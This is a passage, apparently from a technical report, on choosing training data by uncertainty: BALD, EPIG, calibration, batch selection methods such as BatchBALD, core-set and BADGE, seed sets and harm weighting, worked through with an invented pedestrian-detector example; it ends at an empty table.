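Developers can calculate this from an ensemble's predictions alone. For each pair of possible labels, they multiply the probabilities that one member gives to y and y*, then average the products over all members. They compare these joint probabilities with the values expected if the two labels were unrelated. Any difference means that learning y would change the prediction for x*.

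In this example, the candidate is frame B from the table, with member probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05. The members give the same probabilities on an invented target frame that shows another person with an umbrella. The chance that both frames contain a pedestrian is then 0.4525, compared with 0.25 if they were unrelated, and the mutual information is 0.55 bits. On a second target, a child behind a parked car, the members give 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05. They disagree just as much, but the members that are right about the umbrella are no more likely to be right about the child, so the joint probability is 0.25 and the mutual information is zero. If these were the only two targets, the EPIG of frame B would be about 0.27 bits. Its BALD score is 0.71 bits regardless of the targets.

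Bickford Smith and colleagues found the largest differences between methods in messy pools. On a synthetic task with 100,000 unlabelled points, BALD did far worse than random selection because it kept choosing points at the extreme edges. BALD did worse as the pool grew, since larger pools contain more unusual points. In another test, the model had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG beat both BALD and random selection by a wide margin. It also beat BALD on a tidy, balanced pool, though by less.

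The targets do not need labels, and they do not have to come from the pool. In the invented example, rainy nights make up only 1% of the company's pool, but the company could make them a fifth of its targets, stating openly how much those conditions matter. If no better sample is available, developers can draw targets from the pool itself, and EPIG still performed well in the digit experiments when they were drawn this way.

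For classifiers, EPIG takes more arithmetic than BALD. With K members and M targets, the work per candidate is proportional to M × K instead of K. In the invented example, 200,000 candidates, five members and 1,000 targets require a billion small multiplications, but these only combine probabilities that the network has already produced.

Before EPIG was named, MacKay (1992) proposed a similar criterion for a fixed set of inputs, and the variance method of Cohn and colleagues had the same goal. *When, Where, How* (2026) adapts EPIG to tabular foundation models, which make predictions for a table after reading its labelled rows as context. The method adds a candidate row with each possible label in turn and measures how much the predictions for the target rows change. The model does not need retraining, and the score is zero exactly when no possible label would change any target prediction.

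### Numbers, boxes and text

When a model predicts a number, variance takes the place of entropy. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the standard split:

total variance = mean of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

The first term is the noise that the ensemble members predict, and the second is their disagreement. For the first term, developers give each network an additional output for the variance of its own prediction. The network learns this variance without labels for it, because the training loss penalises large errors less where the predicted variance is high, but adds a penalty for high predicted variance on every input.

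Suppose four ensemble members estimate the distance to a pedestrian in two frames. In the first, the estimates are 20, 21, 29 and 30 metres, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres, so the noise term is 4, the disagreement is 20.5 and the total variance is 24.5. In the second, all four members estimate 25 metres with a standard deviation of 5 metres, so the noise term is 25, the disagreement is 0 and the total is 25. Ranking by total variance puts the second frame first, but only the first has disagreement that a label could resolve.

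An object detector outputs many boxes per image, and a segmentation model outputs a label for every pixel. If annotators label whole images, developers have to combine these scores into one score per image, and the method they choose can decide the result. Consider three more invented frames:

- one difficult box with a score of 0.9 and nine easy boxes with 0.05 each
- a crowd of 30 boxes with 0.1 each
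- two boxes with 0.5 each

The maximum selects the first frame, the sum selects the crowd (3.0, against 1.35 and 1.0 for the other frames), and the mean selects the third frame. Sums favour busy scenes, means dilute one serious problem among many easy objects, and a maximum can depend on a single noisy box. Averaging the few highest scores is a reasonable compromise. When uncertainty is measured per pixel, images with many outlines also score highly, because the edges of objects are usually uncertain.

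If an object detector draws no box around a pedestrian, it gives no uncertainty score for that pedestrian. Developers can partly fill this gap by keeping boxes with very low confidence and by counting a box that only some ensemble members draw as a disagreement.

Language models output text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a probability for each. Multiplying the probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, but this penalises length. An answer of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each has an overall probability of only 0.37. Dietterich therefore lists a version that averages over the K tokens z₁ to z_K:

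mean surprisal = −(1/K) · Σ log p(zₖ | earlier tokens, prompt)

Token probabilities mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. Developers can reduce this problem by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing their meanings. Semantic entropy groups two answers together if each implies the other, and then computes the entropy over the groups. If five of ten sampled answers give 1931 as the year a bridge opened and five give 1937, the semantic entropy is 1 bit. If all ten give 1931 in different words, it is zero. This requires generating ten answers per prompt and comparing them.

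The easiest score to get is stated confidence, where the prompt asks the model to write a percentage along with its answer. Developers can use it even when they cannot see the token probabilities. But the percentage is only generated text, so developers need to check it against the model's accuracy on questions with known answers. If most of the percentages are 90% or 95%, many examples will tie and the ranking will be coarse.

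Dietterich classifies token probabilities and semantic entropy as measures of aleatoric uncertainty because all the samples come from one fixed model. A very confident model can give the same wrong date in all ten samples. Disagreement between models is difficult to measure for large language models. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses a variance-based measure because mutual information has no practical estimator at that size. Ensembles are more practical for narrower tasks, and Heiss and colleagues tested their method on ensembles of language models fine-tuned to classify text.

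### Calibration and ranking

An uncertainty score can be good in two ways. It is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the model is right, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It ranks well if wrong answers tend to get higher uncertainty than right ones.

To measure calibration, developers usually sort test examples into bins by confidence and compute:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of examples in bin) · |mean confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

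A model's scores can be perfectly calibrated but fail to rank frames by their chance of error, or vice versa. If the invented detector gave every frame a 2.18% chance of error, which is its true overall error rate, its expected calibration error would be zero, but the scores would be useless for choosing frames. Dividing a set of good scores by ten would ruin their calibration without changing their order.

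If developers label the 2,000 frames with the highest uncertainty scores, only the order of the scores matters. Temperature scaling, the most popular method of recalibration, therefore does little for selection. It divides a model's logits (the raw scores that it converts into probabilities) by a constant T. A T above 1 moves the probabilities of the labels closer together. With two labels, this doesn't change the order of the inputs.

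A fixed threshold requires accurate error probabilities as well as good ranking. If a car saves every frame with an estimated error probability above 10%, an overconfident detector will save too few frames and an underconfident one will save too many. Comparing groups requires the estimates to be accurate within each group, not just overall. Suppose the invented detector's average estimated chance of error is 5% on rainy nights and 2% elsewhere, when the true rates are 20% and 2%. Over all frames the average estimate is 2.03%, close to the true 2.18%, so an overall check would reveal little error. But anyone comparing the two groups would conclude that rainy nights are two and a half times as error-prone as other conditions, when they are ten times as error-prone. Rainy-night frames would also rank too low. Developers therefore need to check calibration separately for each condition they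 care about, on labelled examples drawn at random from that condition.

Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to build prediction intervals guaranteed to contain the true answer with, say, 90% probability on average. Dietterich notes that these intervals capture uncertainty from noisy labels and missing features but not from having too little data, which is the kind developers need to measure when they decide what to collect.

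A score that ranks errors well may still be the wrong one for choosing data. Dietterich shows a result by Geifman and El-Yaniv, who had a classifier abstain on its most uncertain images. The probability of the predicted class identified mistakes better than the variance from Monte Carlo dropout did. That makes it the better score for abstaining, but some of the mistakes it finds will be frames like A, where a label helps little. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, ICLR Blogposts 2025) reports that the best score can differ even between detecting wrong outputs and abstaining from them, which are closely related tasks.

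### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

The case for mutual information assumes that it isolates epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data can reduce. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and about whether "epistemic" and "aleatoric" are useful categories.

Kirchhof and colleagues describe a study by Mucsányi and colleagues of twelve methods for estimating uncertainty, including deep ensembles. Each method's epistemic and aleatoric scores ranked inputs in almost the same order, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The epistemic scores predicted disagreement between human annotators about as well as the aleatoric scores did, although such disagreement is a standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. If the two scores are that similar on a given pool, an ensemble does little to distinguish inputs that are uncertain because the model lacks data from inputs that are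 inherently ambiguous.

Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. Suppose training has ruled out all but two models, one certain that the label is 1 and the other certain that it is 0. Mutual information is then at its maximum, but some researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain plausible, which makes it nearly zero. Mutual information is more useful here for choosing data, because a single label would rule out one of the two models.

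*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used for too many different quantities. One such quantity is the entropy that would disappear with unlimited data, and mutual information is only an estimate of it. The estimate can be very inaccurate when data are scarce, even in simple problems where the model class is right and the computation is exact. In some earlier experiments, assuming that all the uncertainty was reducible would have been more accurate than using mutual information.

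Yet BALD chose better training data than entropy did in the same kinds of experiments where it estimated long-run reducible uncertainty less accurately. The paper attributes this to BALD being better at estimating how much the next label will reveal about the parameters, which matters more when developers choose a few labels at a time. It proposes replacing the two categories with an estimate of how much a specific plan for collecting data is expected to reduce the uncertainty in a specific decision.

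Whether more data reduces a model's uncertainty can depend on where the data are collected, as an example from Young shows. Inputs come from two regions, and all the training data come from the first, where the labels are coin flips. In the second region, every label equals a hidden bit that has no effect on the first. The mutual information for an input in the second region stays at 1 bit however much data developers collect from the first, but a single label from the second reduces it to zero. The usual measure, mutual information, therefore classifies this uncertainty as entirely epistemic, even though it doesn't meet the usual definition, "reducible with more training data", when developers collect only from the first region.

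He concludes that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on where the new data come from, and that a single epistemic score doesn't distinguish between a need for more data and a need for different data. If the invented company's pool contains no snow, labelling the rest of the pool may never settle how the detector behaves in snow, but a day of filming in the mountains could. Young's calculation also covers a second region that is rare but not absent. If a share η of randomly collected examples comes from that region, developers need to collect on the order of 1/η examples at random before the uncertainty falls noticeably.

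Others defend the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Sale and colleagues, in a 2026 paper quoted by Alamri and colleagues, hold that its apparent failures are "better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) offers some practical support. Its method computes epistemic uncertainty from the variance of an ensemble and aleatoric uncertainty from a separate, learned measure of ambiguity. The epistemic score was higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, while the aleatoric score was nearly the same for both and tracked disagreement between annotators. But the method achieved this only on datasets that recorded how annotators had disagreed, so the separation depended on that extra information.

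The dispute matters less for sorting a pool of examples, because a rough estimate can still put useful ones near the top. It matters much more when developers want to know how much new data would reduce the error rate. For that, the learning curve that the National Academies committee suggests is a safer guide than an ensemble, because it measures the effect of data already added.

### Calibrating both kinds at once

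Temperature scaling adjusts total uncertainty with one constant, so it cannot correct a model that overstates one kind of uncertainty and understates the other. Heiss and colleagues say this mismatch is common in deep ensembles. Strong regularisation, which discourages complex models, tends to make each member underconfident and too similar to the others. Raising the temperature then makes the ensemble even more underconfident on ordinary inputs, while lowering it makes the ensemble overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

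Their method, JUCAL, uses two constants. If fₘ(x) stands for the logits of member m, f̄(x) for their mean and M for the number of members, the adjusted prediction is:

p(y|x) = (1/M) · Σ softmax( [(1 − c₂) · f̄(x) + c₂ · fₘ(x)] / c₁ )

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. The constant c₁ is an ordinary temperature, applied to each member before averaging. Values of c₂ above 1 move the members' logits away from their mean, and values below 1 move them towards it. JUCAL tries a grid of values for the two constants and keeps the pair that gives the correct labels in a calibration set the highest average log-probability. Developers need only the members' output probabilities and don't have to retrain anything.

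Among the three invented frames, setting c₂ to 2 raises the mutual information of frame B from 0.71 to 0.97 bits but leaves A and C unchanged, because the members agree on them. Setting c₁ to 2 instead lowers the probabilities in frame C from 0.95 to 0.81. Temperature scaling of the averaged prediction could not distinguish A from B, because that prediction is 0.5 for both.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on text classification. Compared with the best existing calibration methods, it reduced the average negative log-probability of the correct label by up to 15%. It also shrank prediction sets, which list enough labels to include the right one with a given probability, by up to 20%. An ensemble of five models with JUCAL could outperform a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50, so scoring a large pool would take much less compute.

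These results measure prediction quality, and better predictions do not guarantee a better choice of data. The fitting procedure also compares only the averaged prediction with the labels, so it does not directly test whether the split between the two kinds of uncertainty is right. c₂ matters most for unfamiliar inputs, and a random calibration set contains few of them.

### Choosing a score

Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, recommend that developers write down what they need from an uncertainty estimate before picking a method, then test whether the method provides it. For choosing data, the main considerations are how noisy the labels are, how relevant the pool is and how much computing power the developers have.

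| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One trained classifier and clean labels | Margin or entropy | Cannot tell ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones |
| Many ambiguous inputs or noisy labels | Mutual information from an ensemble | Several training runs; misses errors that all members share |
| A large pool with much irrelevant material | EPIG | Needs a sample of target inputs |
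| A model that predicts numbers | Variance between the members' predictions | Depends on how developers trained the members |
| An object detector | Average of the few highest box scores, plus boxes that only some members draw | Misses objects that no member detects |
| A language model that writes free text | Semantic entropy | Several generated answers per prompt |
| A filter running on a vehicle | Entropy or a Bayesian last layer | The threshold needs good calibration |

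Entropy or margin is a sensible starting point, since either takes almost no extra computation once a classifier exists. An ensemble is worth adding only if it changes which frames are selected. The invented company could test this on a few thousand frames by training five members and comparing the top 200 frames by entropy with the top 200 by mutual information. The ensemble isn't worth the extra computation if the two lists are nearly the same, but it probably is if the entropy list is full of frames taken through smeared lenses. In either case, the highest-scoring frames are likely to include many near-duplicates, so the company should not send the top of the list straight to its annotators.

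## Choosing which examples to label

Developers score each example's uncertainty separately but label examples in batches. Suppose a car in the invented example stood in traffic for 200 seconds beside a shop window full of reflections, recording ten frames a second. The 2,000 frames are almost identical, so the detector gives them almost the same score. If their scores are the highest in the pool, these frames fill the whole labeling round, even though labeling one would teach the model nearly as much as labeling all 2,000.

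Retraining after every label would avoid this, but it would take 2,000 training runs and leave the annotators idle during each one. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, give the example of a medical specialist who labels one MRI scan and then has to wait for the model to retrain before labelling the next. To measure the effect of near-copies, they took a set of handwritten digits and added two slightly noisy copies of each image. Labelling the ten images with the highest mutual information in each round then did worse than labelling images selected at random.

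Scores also go out of date as labels arrive. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning* (Kirsch, Farquhar et al., 2021) tracked a digit classifier's scores as it gained labels one at a time. After about 50 labels, the ranking of the images that had started in the top 1% had begun to reverse, because the model had learned from similar ones. Scores frozen at 20 labels were good enough to choose about 20 more, and those frozen at 120 labels were good enough for 50 more. This suggests using small batches at first and larger ones later.

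The easiest remedy is to delete near-copies before scoring. Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026) did this in *General Hazard Detection* for photographs of roads, building sites and warehouses. They used a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when an image changes only slightly. But a hash does not detect when two different scenes would teach the model the same thing.

### Counting shared information once

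BatchBALD extends mutual information from one example to a whole batch. It measures how much all the labels together would reveal about which member of an ensemble is right:

joint information = H(y₁, …, y_b) − mean over members of [H(y₁) + … + H(y_b)]

Here b is the number of examples in the batch, and the first term is the entropy over all combinations of their labels. Information that two labels share counts only once. For example, the invented frame B, a person with an umbrella, has a mutual information of 0.71 bits. The separate scores of B and a near-copy add up to 1.43 bits, but their joint information is 0.88 bits, so the copy adds only 0.17. If B is paired instead with the frame of the child behind a parked car, where the members split differently, the joint information is the full 1.43 bits.

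There are too many possible batches to compare, so the algorithm builds one greedily. It starts with the highest-scoring example, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining example raises the joint information most. The information an example adds never increases as the batch grows, so the greedy batch is guaranteed to have at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the joint information of the best possible batch.

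Each added frame with two possible labels doubles the number of label combinations, so after the first few picks Kirsch and colleagues estimated the entropy from 10,000 sampled combinations. Even so, choosing 500 images from a pool of 10,000 took more than eight hours in the 2021 paper's timings. According to the running-time formula in *BatchBALD*, choosing 2,000 frames from the invented pool with the same number of model samples would take 16 times as long, or about five and a half days. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) offers a faster approximation for large batches.

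A small ensemble also limits how many useful examples BatchBALD can pick. With five members, the labels can provide at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information about which member is right, and four frames like B could use that up. The remaining candidates' scores would then differ by little more than noise. BatchBALD therefore suits batches of about ten, with many model samples, when labels are expensive enough to justify the computation.

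### Covering the pool

Core-set selection chooses examples by distance instead of an uncertainty score. It aims to leave no example in the pool far from a labelled one, measuring distance between the features in the network's last layers. The greedy version repeatedly adds to the batch the example furthest from its nearest labelled neighbour. Sener and Savarese (2017) note in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* that the largest remaining distance is then at most twice the smallest achievable.

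They also show that if the model fits every labelled example perfectly and its loss changes smoothly between inputs, the average loss over the whole pool has an upper bound that grows with the largest distance. A new label improves the bound only if it reduces that distance. After choosing one frame of the shop window, the algorithm would therefore not choose any of the other 1,999 until it had filled every larger gap.

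The method takes little computation. In the paper's test, computing the distances took 104 seconds, and choosing 5,000 images then took 2 seconds. The invented company would need about 4 billion distances between its labelled frames and its pool, then 400 million more while filling the batch.

However, the distances are only as useful as the features. Ash, Zhang and colleagues found in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (2019) that core-set selection often did worse than random selection on complex data when the network's design did not suit the task. The method also uses labels in regions where the model is already right, and it tends to pick outliers. Because of these outliers, a slower version by Sener and Savarese leaves up to 0.01% of the pool uncovered, which would be 20 frames in the invented example. Core-set selection suits large batches when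 the developers have good features but do not yet trust the uncertainty scores.

### Uncertain and different at once

Ash and colleagues designed a method called BADGE to choose examples that are both uncertain and unlike each other. It works as follows:

1. For each example in the pool, treat the model's current answer as the right label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for that label, a list of numbers that describes how training on it would change the weights in the last layer.
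3. Choose one example at random.
4. Choose each further example with a probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already chosen.

Uncertain examples have longer gradients. With two labels and similar features, the length is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to its answer. A frame with p = 0.5 therefore has a gradient five times as long as one with p = 0.9. If the nearest frame already chosen has a confident prediction and a gradient close to zero, the frame with p = 0.5 is 25 times as likely to be chosen next as the one with p = 0.9. Two near-copies have almost the same gradient, so once one is in the batch, the other has almost no chance of being chosen.

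BADGE has no settings to tune, which matters because every change of settings selects different examples that someone then has to label. Ash and colleagues found that ranking by margin did equally well with batches of 100 or 1,000, but fell behind BADGE with batches of 10,000. BADGE has to compute a gradient for every example and the distance from each example to every pick. At the speed the 2021 paper measured for a ten-label task, filling the hypothetical batch would take about nine hours, though a two-label model would take less time because its gradients contain fewer numbers.

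### Drawing at random in proportion to score

The 2021 paper by Kirsch and colleagues proposes a much simpler remedy. It keeps the ordinary scores but draws the batch at random, giving example i with score sᵢ a probability proportional to:

sᵢ^β

With β = 0, every example has the same chance of entering the batch, while a very large β selects the highest-scoring examples. The usual choice is β = 1, which makes an example that scores 0.6 twice as likely to enter the batch as one that scores 0.3.

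Suppose the 2,000 shop-window frames score 0.7 and the rest of the hypothetical pool scores 0.05. About 240 of these near-copies enter the batch with β = 1 and about 1,140 with β = 2, so the exponent should be chosen carefully. Even 240 is too many. The method doesn't check whether examples are alike, so the company should still delete near-copies first.

Random draws took 0.2 seconds in the paper's timings, the same as taking the top of the list. On a set of traffic-camera images with many duplicates and rare classes, they did almost as well as BADGE and much better than uniform random selection. The paper concludes that there is no reason to take the top of the list. Sener and Savarese, however, found that uniform random selection did better than drawing images in proportion to the model's actual loss, even though computing that loss requires all the labels. The images drawn by loss were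 too alike and left large parts of the data uncovered.

The table compares the methods. Except for core-set selection, the times are from the 2021 paper and leave out training.

| Method | Time to choose 500 from 10,000 | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the list | 0.2 s | Small batches late in training | Fills up with near-copies |
| Random draw in proportion to score | 0.2 s | Any model with a numerical score | Does not compare examples |
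| BADGE | 409 s | Classifiers and large batches | Needs a gradient for every example |
| Core-set selection | 106 s for a larger task (5,000 images) | Large batches and good features | Spends labels on easy regions |
| BatchBALD | 29,984 s | About ten expensive labels | Too slow for large batches |

In one benchmark in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), BADGE and core-set selection both outperformed BatchBALD, but simpler combinations of uncertainty and diversity can be competitive when good pretrained features are available. *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models* (2024) first selects the most uncertain examples, 50 times as many as the batch needs. It then groups them into one cluster per label in the batch and labels the example nearest the centre of each cluster. With this change, entropy, margin and BALD did better than methods designed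 for diversity. In the invented example, 50 times the batch would be 100,000 frames, half the pool. Dividing only the 10,000 most uncertain frames into 2,000 clusters would keep the batch closer to the frames that are really difficult for the detector.

Developers can update some uncertainty scores before labelling new examples. The robot-policy score of Keller and colleagues, for example, depends on how close an input is to the training inputs and does not use their labels. Developers could therefore add an unlabelled example to the training inputs, recompute the scores and see the scores of its near-copies fall.

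### The first rounds

With few labels, a model's uncertainty scores are unreliable. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that better scores would not solve the problem, because a new model learns very little from difficult examples. To test this, they trained a network on every label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then used that network's margins as uncertainty scores to choose examples for a new network that started with ten labels. Choosing the examples that the fully trained network was least certain about did even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling.

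They explain this with a model in which some of the data is easy to learn and the rest is hard. Suppose each kind makes up half the data, the error rate on the easy half after x labels is e^(−0.1x), and the hard half needs 20 times as many labels to reach the same error rate. With 10 labels in each half, one more easy label lowers the error rate on the easy half by 3.5 percentage points, while one more hard label lowers the rate on the hard half by 0.5 points. With 100 labels in each half, the easy half has almost no errors left, but another hard label still lowers the rate on the hard half by 0.3 points. If the labels are split evenly, the next label reduces errors more in the hard half once there are about 63 labels in total.

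Hacohen and colleagues start with typical examples. Their method, TypiClust, learns features from the unlabelled pool and divides the data into as many clusters as there are existing labels plus new labels to collect. It then takes one example from each of the largest clusters without a label, choosing the one with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours. Typical examples chosen without clustering were often near-copies of each other, and choosing a random example from each cluster worked less well than choosing a typical one. With ten labels on CIFAR-10, and a training method that also learned from unlabelled images, TypiClust reached 93.2% accuracy, an improvement of 39.4% over random selection.

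Models pretrained on other data make the first round easier because their features are available before anyone labels an example. They also make each round faster. In *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026), keeping the pretrained features fixed cut the time for a round of margin sampling on one image task from 123 minutes to less than one.

How much a carefully chosen first batch helps depends on the task. *Single-Pass Object-Focused Data Selection* (2024) found that, for object detection and segmentation on data with rare classes, choosing the first batch carefully improved the model throughout the later rounds. But in one medical imaging task in *MedCAL-Bench* (2025), core-set selection averaged 71.18 and random selection 71.15. In another, core-set selection averaged 80.77 and random selection 79.45. The benchmark left out uncertainty methods because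 reliable uncertainty scores are hard to get for the first batch.

*Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) warns that classes with too many examples in the seed set can bias later selection, especially if the data is already unbalanced. Choosing typical examples carries the same risk when a dangerous condition is rare, because few of the large clusters will contain examples of it.

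A reasonable rule for the seed set follows from this evidence:

1. Delete near-copies and compute features for the pool with a pretrained model.
2. Give each important condition in the operating domain a minimum number of labels.
3. Within each condition, cluster the examples and label a typical one from each cluster.
4. Choose some of the seed set at random, in case the features or the list of conditions are poor.

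*How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2023) describes a test for deciding when to switch to choosing examples by uncertainty. Developers make three copies of the labelled set and remove about 5% of the examples from each, taking typical examples from the first, atypical ones from the second and random ones from the third. They then train a model on each copy and compare accuracy. The next round collects more of the kind whose removal lowered accuracy most. If that kind is atypical examples, developers switch to a method such as BADGE.

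The test requires choosing which examples to remove without using a model trained on the same labels. When Hacohen and Weinshall chose them with BADGE, removing them always seemed less harmful than removing random ones, and the test never indicated a switch in strategy. When the choice didn't depend on such a model, the best strategy always changed in the same order as the number of labels grew, from selecting typical examples to random ones and then to uncertain ones. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, typical examples worked best at 200 labels and uncertain ones at 30,000, while at 8,000 most methods did about as well as random selection.

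The hypothetical company has 20,000 labels, so it could run this test by removing 1,000 of them at a time. It should also measure the effect on rainy nights separately, because it has only about 200 labelled frames from those conditions. There, the detector may still benefit more from ordinary pedestrians than from the most unusual ones, even if difficult examples would now help it more in daylight.

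### Labelling cost

A budget of 2,000 labels counts every frame equally, however long it takes to label. If the limit is a number of hours instead, developers can divide each frame's score by its labelling time. Suppose annotators need 20 seconds per box. In the earlier example of three frames, the crowd of 30 boxes had the highest total score, 3.0, but would take ten minutes to label, so it scores 0.3 per minute. The frame with ten boxes scores 0.4 per minute and the frame with two scores 1.5, which reverses the original order.

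Dividing by annotation time can also lower the ranking of the frames the company most needs. Annotators probably work more slowly on dark, wet images, so a rainy-night frame would rank lower because it is hard to see. Developers should check which conditions drop in the ranking when they include costs. They also have to count costs outside annotation. A frame already in the pool only has to be labeled, while collecting a new one may also require sending out a car and driver on a rainy night.

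### Weighting by possible harm

Expected loss is one way to take harm into account. A simpler way is to multiply an ordinary uncertainty score by a weight for how serious an error would be. Suppose, in the invented example, frames with reflections have a score of 0.5 and a weight of 1, because an error usually causes only unnecessary braking. Frames with pedestrians on rainy nights have a score of 0.3 and a weight of 10. The weighted scores are 0.5 and 3, so the pedestrian frames are labeled first.

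| Invented frame | Uncertainty score | Harm weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in a shop window | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pedestrian on a rainy night | 0.3 | 10 | 3.0 |

The reflection ranks first by uncertainty alone, but with the weights applied, the pedestrian's score is six times as high as the reflection's. Any weight above 1.7 for the pedestrian would put it first, so the company doesn't need an exact weight to rank these two frames.

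Harm weights also affect the first rounds. In the model with an easy half and a hard half, the best place for the next label shifts from the easy half to the hard half at about 63 labels. If an error in the hard half does ten times as much harm, the shift comes at about 15. A safety-critical system may therefore need difficult examples earlier than accuracy tests suggest.

Safety engineers should set the weights from their analysis of hazards to the whole vehicle, and write them down before anyone sees which frames the weights select. Machine-learning experts can then check how the weights affect the batch. If the people who train the model set the weights alone, they may be tempted to favour conditions where accuracy is easy to improve. The weights also need regular review. Ng and colleagues, who took their definitions of hazards from road rules and workplace regulations, point out that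 what counts as a hazard changes with context and over time.

If a weight is too high, it overwhelms the uncertainty score. With a weight of 10, a rainy-night frame that scores 0.06 outranks the reflection at 0.5, and the company may spend its budget on rainy-night pedestrians that the detector already recognises. If a weight is too low, or nobody thought of the hazard, frames showing the hazard stay at the bottom of the list round after round, so they don't get the labels that could reveal the model's mistake.

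If the uncertainty score is already an expected loss, it includes the harm of an error, and multiplying it by a weight would count that harm twice. The weight also should not depend on the detector finding a pedestrian, because examples with pedestrians it misses would then get no extra weight. Basing the weight on driving conditions is safer, and the company can infer these from the time of day and whether the windscreen wipers are on.

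### A safety-aware proposal for driving

*Safety-aware Active Learning with Perceptual Ambiguity and Severity Assessment* (Rajendran, Ollier and colleagues, 2022) proposes an acquisition function that combines uncertainty and diversity with human judgements of ambiguity and harm. It is a position paper that describes an experiment on recognising traffic lights but reports no results.

The function averages four scores for each image:

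- perceptual ambiguity, which annotators rate on five levels from very low to very high
- criticality, which combines the harm an error could do with visible conditions that make one more likely
- uncertainty, measured by the entropy of an ensemble's predictions
- diversity, measured by how far the image's features are from their average in the training data

An example may be ambiguous even if the model's scores don't show it. For instance, an image may show a red light for one lane and a green light for another, so the right answer depends on which lane the car is in.

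For criticality, an annotator first rates the likely consequences of misreading the light as negligible, light, severe or fatal. Unless the answer is "negligible", the annotator then says whether anything visible could interfere with recognition, such as bad weather or something blocking the camera. Experts have given each such factor an exposure value, which the annotator does not see. The score is:

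criticality = severity × (sum of the exposure values of the factors present)

For illustration, if a fatal outcome has a value of 3, rain 0.4 and glare 0.2, an image with both rain and glare has a criticality of 1.8.

People cannot rate every image in a large pool, so two small extra models learn to predict the ratings from the main network's features. When their predictions differ from an annotator's ratings, the system saves the image, and it retrains the models once it has saved enough images. Errors in these models affect only the choice of data and do not directly change what the car detects.

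The proposal divides the work sensibly, since annotators judge what they can see and experts set the exposure values. But the formula gives a clearly visible red light a criticality of zero because no factor interferes with recognition, even if misreading the light would be fatal. A detector can make errors in clear conditions too. Adding a small base exposure to every image would fix this.

Averaging the four scores is also questionable. They have different scales, so the score that varies most will dominate the average unless the developers rescale them. A high ambiguity score can offset a criticality of zero, which could fill the batch with confusing but harmless images. Multiplying uncertainty by harm, as in the example above, avoids that. If an image is ambiguous because it lacks the necessary information, labeling it may not improve the model. The planned experiment would compare the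 combined score with each of its parts and with random selection, which is the right test of whether the extra ratings are worth the annotators' time.

### Filling the batch

In the invented example, a random batch of 2,000 frames contains about 20 from rainy nights, which raises the number of labelled rainy-night frames from 200 to about 220. A guided batch of the same size that is half rainy night adds 1,000, for a total of 1,200. If each doubling of the labelled rainy-night frames continued to remove a fifth of the errors, the detector's error rate on rainy nights would fall from 20% to 19.4% with the random batch and to about 11% with the guided one.

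The second estimate assumes that the 1,000 frames are as varied as the first 200. If they all come from a few drives, the gain will be smaller, so the company should limit how many it takes from each drive. After this round, the company will also have used half the rainy-night frames in its pool. Another round like it would use up the rest, and the company would then have to record more.

The company should reserve part of each batch for random draws. These can reveal confident errors, as well as hazards that the weights leave out. They also provide a representative sample for checking calibration, although frames that the company later uses as test data must stay out of training. A batch might look like this:

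| Part of the batch | Frames | Rainy-night frames |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy nights, by uncertainty and diversity | 900 | 900 |
| Rainy nights, at random | 100 | 100 |
| Other conditions, by weighted score and diversity | 800 | 0 |
| Whole pool, at random | 200 | about 2 |

The 10% share for random draws from the whole pool is a judgement. If the detector makes a certain kind of confident error on 1% of all frames, 200 random frames have an 87% chance of including at least one example. If the error occurs on 0.1% of frames, the chance is 18%, rising to 63% after five rounds. The 100 random rainy-night frames help find confident errors where they are most dangerous, since the draw from the whole pool includes only about two rainy-night frames.

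## How machine-learning experts and data scientists turn uncertain cases into new data

The acquisition function gives developers a list of scored examples. People need several kinds of expertise to turn that list into training data. For *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 people at five companies in the Swedish car industry about this work. They held group interviews because they did not expect any one person to have all the relevant expertise.

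Researchers found in interviews that developers often arrive at the right dataset through repeated exchanges between machine-learning experts, who train the model and interpret its uncertainty, and data scientists, who analyse, specify and gather the data. One interviewee's team used uncertainty estimates to ask, "What do we need to learn more from?" Domain experts and safety engineers also take part in these exchanges. The table lists suggestions for what each group should pass on.

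| From | To | What the handover should contain |
|---|---|---|
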